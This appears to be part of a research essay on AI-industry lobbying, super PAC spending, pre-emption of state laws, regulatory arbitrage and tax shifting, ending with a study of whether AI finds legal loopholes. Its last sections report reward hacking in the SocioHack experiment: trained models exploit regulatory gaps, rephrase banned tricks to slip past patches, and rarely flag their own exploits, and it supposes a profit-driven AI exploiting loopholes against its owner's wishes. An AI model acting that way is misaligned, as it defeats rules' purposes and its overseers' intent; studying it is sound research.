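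The three filings for the third quarter add up to $5.8 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but those don't change the sum of the three filings. The group may have counted some fees twice by adding reports from outside lobbying firms, whose fees the companies' own filings should already include, so the lower figure is safer. Both counts show a steep rise, and the watchdog's is nearly 60 per cent higher than a year earlier.

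Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI early in the year, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Many other organisations now lobby on AI too. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that over a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI issues.

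Anthropic's lobbying filing included a children's online safety bill and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for their electricity, while OpenAI's included copyright and oversight of AI safety, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. The filings don't show which side a company took on an issue, such as whether it wanted a safety bill strengthened or defeated, so a rise in spending does not by itself show that companies are pushing for weaker rules.

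The sums are also tiny for companies of this size. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Anthropic's nine months of lobbying therefore cost less than 0.001 per cent of the company's value. It could easily spend a hundred times as much. Presumably it expects further spending to achieve little, or worries about how it would look.

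### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

The industry's election spending was much larger. In 2026, people in the AI industry funded two rival networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, advocates light federal regulation in place of state laws. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to support stricter rules. Its donors include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei.

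Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the stricter network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the network's nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. This condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because a group that can pay its staff with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donations on adverts.

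These totals include money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that all of the money was on the side of no regulation. Campaign Legal Center, which wants to limit such spending, counted over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups, a figure that includes donors to both sides.

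Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and at least 41 of them won, while Public First backed 17 and 10 won. The difference mostly reflects Leading the Future's choice of candidates, many of whom were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races. Donations to certain winners don't decide who takes the seat, but they may help the donor get a hearing from the winner later.

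Even that return is uncertain. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI regulation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that its largest late bet was $4.8 million, spent through a closely linked super PAC to support Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost, in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Democrats did well across the country, so AI alone doesn't explain her defeat. But in an NBC exit poll two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and many Democrats had campaigned against technology companies.

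### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, sponsored the RAISE Act, a law that sets safety requirements for companies developing the most advanced AI. When he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, Leading the Future made him its first target. It was following the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of raising so much money that legislators fear becoming the next target.

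Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Using federal records, Sledge counted a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

The industry's spending may not have caused his defeat, since his supporters' network spent nearly twice as much and still lost. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that the candidate was not close to leading when the attacks began, and thought they had boosted his campaign. He might have lost by more or by less if neither network had spent anything.

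His defeat could matter more for its effect on other legislators. A state senator considering an AI bill may decide against it to avoid $8 million of hostile adverts, and she is unlikely to say so publicly. This kind of deterrence would satisfy Carpenter and Moss's requirement for industry action, but researchers would struggle to detect it. The November results suggest that the deterrence was limited. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

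Leading the Future also lost support over its campaign against Bores. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI's employees objected, and that Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. An AI-controlled firm with hardly any employees would face no such objections from inside.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, months before the primary, but only after negotiations cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Technology companies had lobbied against the stronger version. If their lobbying produced that cut, it changed New York's law far more than the primary did.

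### The attempt to override state laws

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. A reasonable argument for it is that a company selling the same model in every state may have to meet many different definitions and reporting deadlines, which is hardest for small companies. Leading the Future (2025) says it wants a "clear, and consistent national regulatory framework". A federal standard as protective as the best state laws could serve both the industry and the public.

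In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without creating federal rules to replace them. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll from that September in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed AI's development. Polls can't settle what the public interest is, but the moratorium would have departed from it fairly clearly.

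The proposed moratorium on state AI laws was never enacted. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill, although its supporters needed only a simple majority under the budget procedure. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the industry's supporters tried to move policy, but Congress stopped them.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. A president can't repeal a state's law by order, so this was not the ban on state regulation that Birhane and colleagues describe. In April 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* still called overturning state laws a distant goal. The AI super PACs were still fighting over the issue after the November election, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

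The order changed federal policy in a direction much of the industry wanted. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, and Andreessen's investment firm also campaigned for pre-emption. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. It is much harder to show that any company caused the order, because Trump and many of his advisers already favoured light regulation. The order may be a case of corrosive capture, or the president and the companies may simply have wanted the same thing.

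### The California bills

California's governor signed AI bills in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had backed. Companies may back a sensible bill as readily as a self-serving one. To tell which kind these were, we would have to compare each bill as introduced with the signed version, find out who asked for each change, and check whether the costs fell mainly on smaller rivals.

In 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and Wiener accepted several of them. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it judged models by their size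 and cost regardless of how people used them.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. It leaves out the earlier bill's audits and shutdown requirement.

SB 53 is closer to what the industry wanted than SB 1047 was, but further from it than having no law. Whether this suggests weak capture depends on one's view of SB 1047. There is a case for it if the public interest required audits, but if SB 1047 would have done more harm than good, the change corrected a mistake. The companies' opposition plausibly contributed to the veto of SB 1047, though some academics and Democratic members of Congress also opposed the bill. Anthropic's requests for amendments count as industry action as much as OpenAI's opposition does.

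SB 53 does not fit Stigler's account of regulation that keeps out newcomers, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A compliance programme that costs $2 million a year would take 0.4 per cent of revenue at a company earning $500 million, but 20 per cent at one earning $10 million. Exempting small companies removes most of this problem, so whether the 2026 bills contain a similar exemption is better evidence of capture than a list of their supporters.

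The rival networks' campaign money deserves equal suspicion. UA.News reports that Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener's campaign for Congress. If Leading the Future was seeking influence when it opposed the author of New York's law, so was the Anthropic-backed Public First when it supported the author of California's. The money can't have caused SB 1047 or SB 53, because Public First did not yet exist when Newsom signed SB 53, but it could still affect what Wiener does in Congress.

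### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, and Infobae reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

The public benefits if someone outside these companies can inspect their most capable systems and, if necessary, order changes. The accord allows some inspection but gives outsiders no power to order changes. A good law would provide more, but no federal law previously required such audits, so the companies did not escape an existing duty by signing.

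The accord would be more worrying if it took the place of a binding law. In a 2000 study of environmental policy, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued that companies may voluntarily cut pollution by just enough that campaigners no longer find a law worth fighting for. In their model the public can still be better off, because it gets cleaner air without the expense of campaigning for a law. But this depends on companies making the cuts, and a company that breaks its promise under the accord faces no legal penalty.

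There is little sign so far that the accord has ended demands for regulation. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas about safety incidents and privacy. The companies also may not have chosen the accord's weak terms, since the president may have wanted nothing stronger. The case for capture will be much stronger if legislators in the next Congress drop a bill that has enough support to pass and give the accord as their reason. That case would apply to all six signatories, including any that say they favour binding rules.

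### Where the companies agree

Spending on opposite sides protects the public only on questions that divide the companies. NDTV Profit points out that both super PAC networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry. Neither has an obvious reason to oppose, for example, the antitrust protection that OpenAI sought for companies that share information with competitors. Such protection could help companies warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models. Few voters will read its wording, and if Congress drafted it too broadly, it could also help companies coordinate on prices or release dates.

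AI companies broadly share an interest in cheap power for their data centres, but Stigler's account of regulatory capture fits electricity less well. It works best when each person's loss is too small to notice, and people who live near data centres have noticed the effect on their bills. In 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict new data centre construction.

Carpenter and Moss's test is also poor at detecting influence that prevents change. If an industry stops a good bill in committee, policy has not changed, and a critic has to show that the bill would otherwise have passed. This matters for Leading the Future, whose spokesman noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group that wants to stop a federal safety law therefore needs only 41 senators, and could succeed even if it lost most of the races it entered. But 41 senators can usually also stop a federal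 law that overrides state laws, so a deadlocked Senate would leave California's and New York's AI laws in force.

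## Legal restructuring and the choice of jurisdiction

A firm that fails to get a rule changed can sometimes use legal restructuring, which means changing its entities, ownership, contracts or location so that the rule no longer applies. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage when the firm gets lighter legal treatment but its business stays the same in substance. The evidence again comes from firms run by people.

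### What a firm can change

A software company with a Delaware charter, a California office and customers in many countries, for example, can change five main things, each of which affects a different set of the rules it must follow.

| What the firm changes | Example | Rules that may change | Rules that mostly stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its entities | It puts a risky product into a new subsidiary | Whose assets an injured customer can claim | Safety law for the product |
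| Who owns its assets | It sells its patents to a foreign subsidiary | Where the income from the patents is taxable | Patent law in each country where it sells |
| Its contracts | It replaces employees with contractors | Employment duties and payroll taxes | Any rule that depends on how people really work |
| Its place of incorporation | It moves its charter to Texas | Shareholders' rights and directors' duties | Californian employment law, and product law everywhere |
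| Its place of activity | It moves its office and staff to Texas | Employment law, state taxes and permits | The law wherever its customers are |

The first four changes are mostly changes to legal documents, and courts sometimes rule on how a firm operates rather than on what its documents say. Uber's contracts described its British drivers as independent contractors, but in 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that they were workers entitled to the minimum wage, because of how much control Uber had over them.

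Firms can also lobby to protect a structure they have already built. A 2019 California law made it much harder to treat drivers as contractors. Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a 2020 ballot measure that exempted them, and voters passed it.

### The internal affairs doctrine

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the American state that chartered a company governs how the company is run internally. Without it, a company with shareholders in 50 states might face 50 conflicting rules on how to elect its directors. But the doctrine also lets managers choose the law that governs their own duties, if they can get shareholders to approve moving the company's charter.

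Tesla's move from Delaware to Texas shows how much the choice of jurisdiction can matter. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's 2018 pay package, then worth about $56 billion, in a lawsuit brought by a man who had owned nine Tesla shares when he sued. That June, Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company's charter to Texas. A Texas law of May 2025 lets listed companies stop shareholders with less than 3 per cent of the shares from suing directors on the company's behalf, and Tesla adopted that threshold within days. Tesla was worth roughly $1 trillion, so a shareholder would have needed about $30 billion of shares to bring such a suit. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025, but the threshold still protects Tesla's directors.

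LoPucki thinks lawyers understate the effects of choosing where to incorporate. That state's law also governs who may form a company, what the founders must disclose and how far humans must take part in running it. These rules affect people who never chose to deal with the company, and they largely determine whether an AI-controlled firm can exist there.

A few jurisdictions limit a firm's choice of jurisdiction. California and New York apply some of their own company law to firms chartered elsewhere, and several European countries have traditionally required a company to incorporate where it has its head office. The European Court of Justice weakened the European rule in its 1999 *Centros* decision. A Danish couple planned to do all their company's business in Denmark but had formed it in Britain, which, unlike Denmark, had no minimum capital requirement for such a company. The court held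 that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's branch.

### Charter competition

Charter competition is rivalry between jurisdictions to attract incorporations by offering company law that companies prefer. LoPucki argues that this competition makes AI control of companies "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate. States earn money from charters and companies prefer fewer restrictions, so he expects the competition to end in no meaningful regulation. If one state banned AI control, AI-controlled companies could move their charters to another state. The ban would therefore work only once nearly every jurisdiction had adopted it.

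Moving a charter is fairly easy. A company can merge into a new company in the destination jurisdiction, sell its assets to that company and dissolve, or convert directly if both jurisdictions allow it. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company register while it continues to exist at home, which gives it a second legal home in case the first turns hostile. LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that six offered at least one way in and one way out, while China and Japan offered neither.

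LoPucki's conclusion is too strong, because he also accepts that a government can seize a foreign company's local assets and make local business conditional on obeying its rules. A country could require every firm that sells there to declare whether an AI controls it, whatever the rules in the firm's home state. He points out that governments have mostly chosen not to use this power. American states, for example, usually require an outside company only to register, name someone who can receive lawsuits and pay a fee. But governments might choose differently if AI-controlled firms began to cause harm.

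Many scholars think charter competition improves company law. If a state lets managers exploit shareholders, investors will pay less for shares in companies chartered there, so managers who want to raise money have a reason to choose a state with better law. This argument offers little reassurance about AI-controlled firms because it depends on outside investors, and a firm with one owner, or none, may not need to sell shares.

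The states' attempts to attract unusual companies provide some evidence. Wyoming, Tennessee and Vermont passed special laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members typically vote with digital tokens and whose rules run as code on a blockchain. Blaszczyk, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*, argues that these laws will not start a race to the bottom, because they are stricter than the law for ordinary LLCs. Wyoming's law, for instance, dissolves a DAO once no natural person controls it. Several hundred DAOs have registered in Wyoming, but some prominent projects chose ordinary Delaware LLCs. Blaszczyk acknowledges that nobody has yet done the quantitative study needed to settle how well the special laws work.

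Blaszczyk's argument counts against LoPucki's prediction of a new race between jurisdictions, but it supports LoPucki's worry about lax law. The ordinary LLC already lets founders do almost anything, so they have little reason to seek out a special law. They may have little reason to use Delaware's proposed AIC either.

US states are competing harder for large companies. Fasken reports that Delaware was home to 68 per cent of the Fortune 500 in 2022 and almost 80 per cent of new stock market listings, but that Texas and Nevada have since challenged it with laws that favour managers. Dropbox and Andreessen's investment firm moved to Nevada, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved to Texas.

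In March 2025 Delaware responded with a law that makes it harder to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Most such deals are now protected if either an independent committee or the other shareholders approve them. The law also narrowed the records that shareholders can inspect, and under it nobody with less than a third of the votes counts as a controlling shareholder. The judge had found that Musk controlled the deal over his Tesla pay package, although he held about 22 per cent of the company when its board approved it.

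The bill became law about five weeks after its introduction, so the threat of companies leaving can change a state's law quickly. Supporters said it made the law more predictable, while critics said it sacrificed shareholders' interests to protect the state's revenue. The changes concern disputes inside companies. They give a firm's controller more security against its shareholders but don't exempt the firm from any rule that protects its customers or workers.

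### OpenAI's recapitalisation

Some restructurings also need officials' consent. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and from 2019 it raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

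State attorneys general make sure that charities use their assets for charitable purposes, so OpenAI had to negotiate its restructuring with two of them. Delaware's attorney general had authority because the nonprofit had its charter there, and California's because the nonprofit had assets and operations there. OpenAI would still have had to negotiate with California's attorney general if it had moved the charter to another state.

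In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the business. It completed the recapitalisation that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, in the new company and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general of major changes in its governance and promised to stay in California.

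The attorneys general therefore won a lot, but so did OpenAI, which removed the cap on returns and could offer investors ordinary shares. The foundation's control may be weaker than it seems, because nearly all its directors initially sat on the company's board too and would in effect be supervising themselves.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general's cooperation because it had started as a charity. An ordinary company can usually make a similar change with only its shareholders' approval, and a company with a single owner needs only that owner's signature. The case shows that officials can extract concessions when the law gives them a say, but an AI-controlled firm that began as an ordinary LLC would not need their cooperation.

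### Moving profits between countries

The best-measured effects of restructuring are on tax. Suppose a group earns $1 billion a year in a country that taxes profits at 25 per cent, so it owes $250 million. It transfers its patents to a subsidiary in a country with a 5 per cent tax and pays the subsidiary $800 million a year to use them. The royalty counts as a cost, so the first country taxes only $200 million and collects $50 million. The subsidiary pays $40 million in tax on the royalty. The group's total tax bill falls to $90 million, although its staff do the same work in the same place as before.

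Ignoring exemptions, a 15 per cent minimum tax would raise the subsidiary's bill to $120 million and the group's to $170 million, cutting the annual saving from $160 million to $80 million. The group would still have a reason to shift profits as long as the first country's rate was above 15 per cent.

Gidron, Wier and Zucman describe two other methods in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*. A group can sell goods cheaply to its own subsidiary in a low-tax country, or have a high-tax subsidiary borrow from a low-tax one and deduct the interest. Tax authorities can in principle stop all three methods by insisting that companies in a group charge each other what they would charge unrelated companies, but they are short of staff, and often unrelated companies have never traded anything comparable to the patent.

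Gidron and colleagues estimate that multinationals shifted 34 per cent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2023, up from 4 per cent in 1975. Foreign profits here are those a company books outside its headquarters country. The shifting cost governments about 8 per cent of their corporate tax revenue. It peaked just before the United States cut its corporate tax rate in 2018, and by 2023 it had fallen below its 2015 level. American multinationals account for all of the decline since 2018.

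The estimate compares foreign and local firms in each haven. In Ireland, foreign firms made about $6.67 of profit for every dollar they paid in wages in 2023, while local firms made around 50 cents in the original 2015 data. Gidron and colleagues assume that foreign firms would be no more profitable than local ones without profit shifting, and count the excess profit as shifted. Some foreign firms may be that much more productive, but earlier work on American multinationals found that differences in industry, equipment and research spending did not explain the gap, and payments from high-tax countries to havens came to nearly the same total.

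### The minimum tax after the exemption for American groups

The global minimum tax, agreed in 2021 through the OECD, applies to groups with annual revenue above €750 million. By January 2026, more than 65 countries had begun implementing it, according to CommBank's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026).

If a subsidiary pays less than 15 per cent tax, three rules determine who collects the difference. The country where the subsidiary books the profit can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can. The last rule was meant to make the tax work even if a haven and the parent's country both refused to take part. It is a possible answer to LoPucki's claim that rules on companies work only if nearly every country adopts them, because a few large markets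 could in principle enforce a rule against firms based anywhere.

American opposition tested that idea. The United States withdrew from the agreement in January 2025. Congress then considered an extra tax on people and companies from countries that used the last rule, as Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* explains. In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from the second and third rules, and the Trump administration got Congress to drop the retaliatory tax. In January 2026, 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted the exemption.

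Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*. In the example above, an American group would still pay $170 million if the subsidiary's country had a top-up tax. Without one, the group would face only the US minimum tax on foreign profits, which has a lower rate and pools all foreign income, so high tax in one country offsets low tax in another. If all of the group's $1 billion came from abroad, its total bill would be roughly $135 million.

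Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* raises the possibility that some foreign groups will move their parent companies to the United States to get the exemption. The countries have promised to review the arrangement by 2029.

*MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, a working paper by the OECD (2026), compared groups just above the tax's €750 million threshold with groups just below it. It found that companies covered by the tax paid higher effective rates in its first year, with no statistically significant sign that they cut investment or jobs. Companies like Apple and Microsoft are much larger than the groups near the threshold, though, and may respond differently.

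The OECD estimates that the global minimum tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of global corporate tax revenue, according to a news report carried by WDEZ. Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* notes that the OECD had projected 6.5 to 8.1 per cent in 2024. Part of the gap may close as more countries adopt the tax, but the OECD has lowered its long-run estimate to between 3.2 and 5.4 per cent. After accounting for the American exemption, it now expects profit shifting to fall by between 23 and 45 per cent, so more than half would continue even at the top of that range.

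Tax havens have not lost much business so far. In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, Speck (2026) quotes a Financial Times report in which Guernsey's treasury lead said fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda all expect large gains in revenue, since they can now collect the top-up tax themselves. Speck asks whether havens will start competing through lighter regulation instead of low tax, which would suit a firm that cares more about secrecy or control than about tax.

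### Market access

A firm that incorporates elsewhere must still follow the laws of the places where it sells. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. Within the United States, California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, including pork from other states. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023. Farmers in Iowa can ignore it only if they stop selling to California, which eats about 13 per cent of the country's pork.

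Regulators can also act quickly against a foreign firm. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and control over their data.

Which country's criminal law applies to a firm depends mostly on where the firm acts and whom it harms. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, claimed for years to have no headquarters, but in 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in prison, though President Trump later pardoned him. If an AI controlled the firm, prosecutors could still fine the company, seize its assets and charge any people who helped it break the law.

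This limit is weaker in small markets. If a rule costs a firm $30 million a year in a country where it earns $20 million, it does better by leaving, and the government may give in if its citizens depend on the product. In August 2023 Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, which is not a particularly small market, rather than pay publishers under a new law.

An online firm with no local staff or property is also harder to punish. A government would have to act through the businesses the firm relies on, such as banks, app stores and cloud providers. This can work well against a firm that needs ordinary customers, but less well against one that takes cryptocurrency and deals mainly with other software.

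### What AI would make cheaper

AI would reduce the cost of comparing laws, drafting contracts between subsidiaries and preparing filings. It could also help a firm notice changes in the law and work out whether moving a subsidiary would be profitable. These uses don't show whether AI can find entirely new loopholes. Any large firm's advisers already know most of the methods described above, so the firm would save on fees without necessarily gaining an advantage over its rivals.

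Smaller firms might gain more from cheap AI tax advice than the largest firms. Clifford, Miethe and Semelet studied German tax records and found that larger groups were more likely to have subsidiaries in tax havens, and that the amount of profit they shifted rose steeply with size. If smaller groups shift less because advice is expensive, cheap AI advice would spread the practice, and the minimum tax would not stop groups below the €750 million threshold. That would reduce government revenue, but also the largest firms' advantage. If smaller groups shift less because they have fewer valuable patents to move, cheaper advice will make less difference.

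Even if the legal work were free, the group could still owe a large amount of tax for moving a patent. A patent that earns $800 million a year might be worth $8 billion, or ten times its annual income. If the group sold it to the subsidiary at that price, a 25 per cent tax on the gain could cost $2 billion. If the move saved $80 million a year under the minimum tax, the group would need 25 years to recover the $2 billion, ignoring interest. Moving a patent is much cheaper before anyone knows that it is valuable, which gives a new firm an advantage over an old one, and an AI-controlled firm could choose its structure on its first day.

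Many restructurings also require real staff and property. Some exemptions from the minimum tax depend on how much a company spends on staff and physical assets in a country. For example, the 2026 package protects certain tax incentives up to 5.5 per cent of either local payroll or depreciation on local physical assets, whichever is higher. A subsidiary with a $20 million payroll and little equipment could protect only $1.1 million of incentives. One with no employees would get nothing for payroll, but might still benefit if it owned a data centre.

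AI does not remove the need for other people's consent to a restructuring. A listed company usually needs a shareholder vote to move its charter to another jurisdiction, and lenders and landlords may have to agree before a contract passes to a new company. Banks need a licence, which they cannot simply transfer to a subsidiary abroad. These requirements slow an established firm much more than a new one with few owners, little debt and an unregulated business.

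Some tests for where a company belongs may also stop working if an AI makes the decisions. Britain generally treats a company formed abroad as resident for tax if its central management and control is in Britain, which courts usually judge by where its directors actually make decisions. But an AI making those decisions might run on servers in three countries and move between them every hour. A court could instead look at where the people who can change the AI's instructions live, but that would not help if nobody could change them.

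Tax authorities could also use AI to compare thousands of royalty agreements and flag the prices that look least plausible, which would help with the staff shortage that Gidron and colleagues describe. But they would still need access to the firm's documents, and the firm would know far more than they did about what its patents were worth.

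## Can AI systems find and exploit loopholes?

A loophole is a gap between a rule's wording and its purpose. American copyright law once let coin-operated machines play music in public without paying the songwriters. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) explains that this exception was meant for penny arcades, but jukebox operators took advantage of it in the 1920s. They lobbied to keep it, and Congress did not end it until 1976.

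Regulatory arbitrage doesn't always need a loophole, because a firm may move to a country that has deliberately set a low tax rate. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "societal hacking" for cases where a model trained to get good results under a set of rules learns, without being asked, to obey their wording while defeating their purpose. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) defines a legal zero-day as an undiscovered flaw in the law that causes immediate and lasting disruption once somebody finds it. The term "zero-day" comes from computer security, where it means a flaw that the software's makers have had no time to fix.

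AI would help a firm most if it could find loopholes that rivals had missed. Nobody appears to have documented a company profiting from a loophole that an AI discovered. The evidence comes from tests, mostly of models that are now out of date.

### What holds arbitrage back

Firms exploit differences between laws less than one might expect, given how much laws differ. The law professor Victor Fleischer tried to explain why in *Regulatory Arbitrage*. In the abstract, which appears in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), he writes that the rich and well-advised do escape burdens that other people bear, but that constraints limit how far they can go. Pollman lists the five he identified: laws against avoidance, transaction costs, lawyers' professional reputations, their ethics, and politics.

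AI would do most to lower transaction costs, mainly by making legal work cheaper. A firm won't pay lawyers $300,000 for a restructuring that saves it $100,000, but it will go ahead if AI cuts the bill to $30,000. AI would do less to lower other transaction costs, such as those of bargaining with the parties to a deal and making sure they keep their promises.

AI could also remove the professional and ethical constraints. A lawyer may refuse to put her name to an aggressive scheme because she could lose her licence, a risk that an AI system doesn't face. But Fleischer thought these constraints were almost trivial in practice, so removing them might not change much. It may matter more that fewer people would know about the scheme and be able to report it.

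AI does not weaken the political constraint, because a firm that needs official approval for a merger has a reason to stay on good terms with the government whether people or AI systems run it. Pollman adds that a company that moves to benefit from one law also gets the new place's other laws, its workers and its investors. An AI-controlled firm with hardly any employees would need less from any one place, so it could choose its location more freely.

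### The SocioHack experiment

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether AI finds loopholes without being asked. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training adjusts it towards the ones that score well. Models trained this way sometimes score well without doing what their designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Liu and colleagues reasoned that regulations resemble scoring systems because their thresholds and exceptions also capture only part of what regulators intended.

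SocioHack is a set of 72 simulated environments. Thirty-two are based on real regulations, with later fixes for their loopholes removed. Another 20 have invented rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 place the same invented rules in imaginary worlds.

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It read a regulation and a description of how outcomes would be scored, then wrote a plan in ordinary language. Google's Gemini 3 Flash worked out which actions the plan involved, what would happen and how many points the plan earned. When a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch forbidding the exploit, and later plans had to comply with it.

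In the historical environments, the trained model's plans matched 61.25 per cent of the fixes that real institutions had made. About nine in ten of the strategies it found matched a real fix (a precision of 90.85 per cent). Liu and colleagues compared the trained model with three methods that made the same number of attempts without training.

| Method | Historical fixes matched | Precision on historical rules | Fixes matched, invented rules | Fixes matched, imaginary worlds |
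|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Many plans written in one go | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the latest patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and mutating earlier plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

The untrained model did nearly as well as the trained one just by writing many plans, so most of the ability was there before training. Training added 7.5 percentage points on the historical rules, but did no better than the best alternative on the other two sets. However, a model trained on the historical rules did better on those two sets than a model trained on them directly, by over 15 points in the best case. This suggests that practice on real regulations teaches a skill that carries over to new ones.

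Four other open models matched between 46 and 52 per cent of the historical fixes after the same training. One of them has only 4 billion parameters and could run on a good laptop, so if this ability is useful in practice, large firms will not be the only ones able to use it.

The usual safeguards did little to stop the model from finding loopholes. Models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked outright for loopholes, but they almost never refused when the task was to get a high score. When the trained model reviewed its own loopholes, it flagged only 37 per cent of them as exploitative. Making the simulated penalties 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found in the end. An AI told to maximise profit might therefore exploit loopholes even if its owner doesn't want it to, especially if the firm keeps training the AI on the firm's financial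 results.

### What happened when the loopholes were patched

Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the historical environments. The model found 219 distinct loopholes across the five, and the system added 198 patches. Many patches banned the wording of a plan but not the underlying trick, so the model later reused the trick in more compliant language. Liu and colleagues conclude that patching and exploitation would go on indefinitely.

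Their figures suggest that patching works somewhat better than that. In most environments, scores peaked early and then fell. In the final round, no plans passed in four of the five environments, which suggests that the patches were by then blocking almost everything the model wrote. But one environment had 58 patches by the end, and a real regulation with 58 extra prohibitions would also burden honest firms.

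### How far to trust the result

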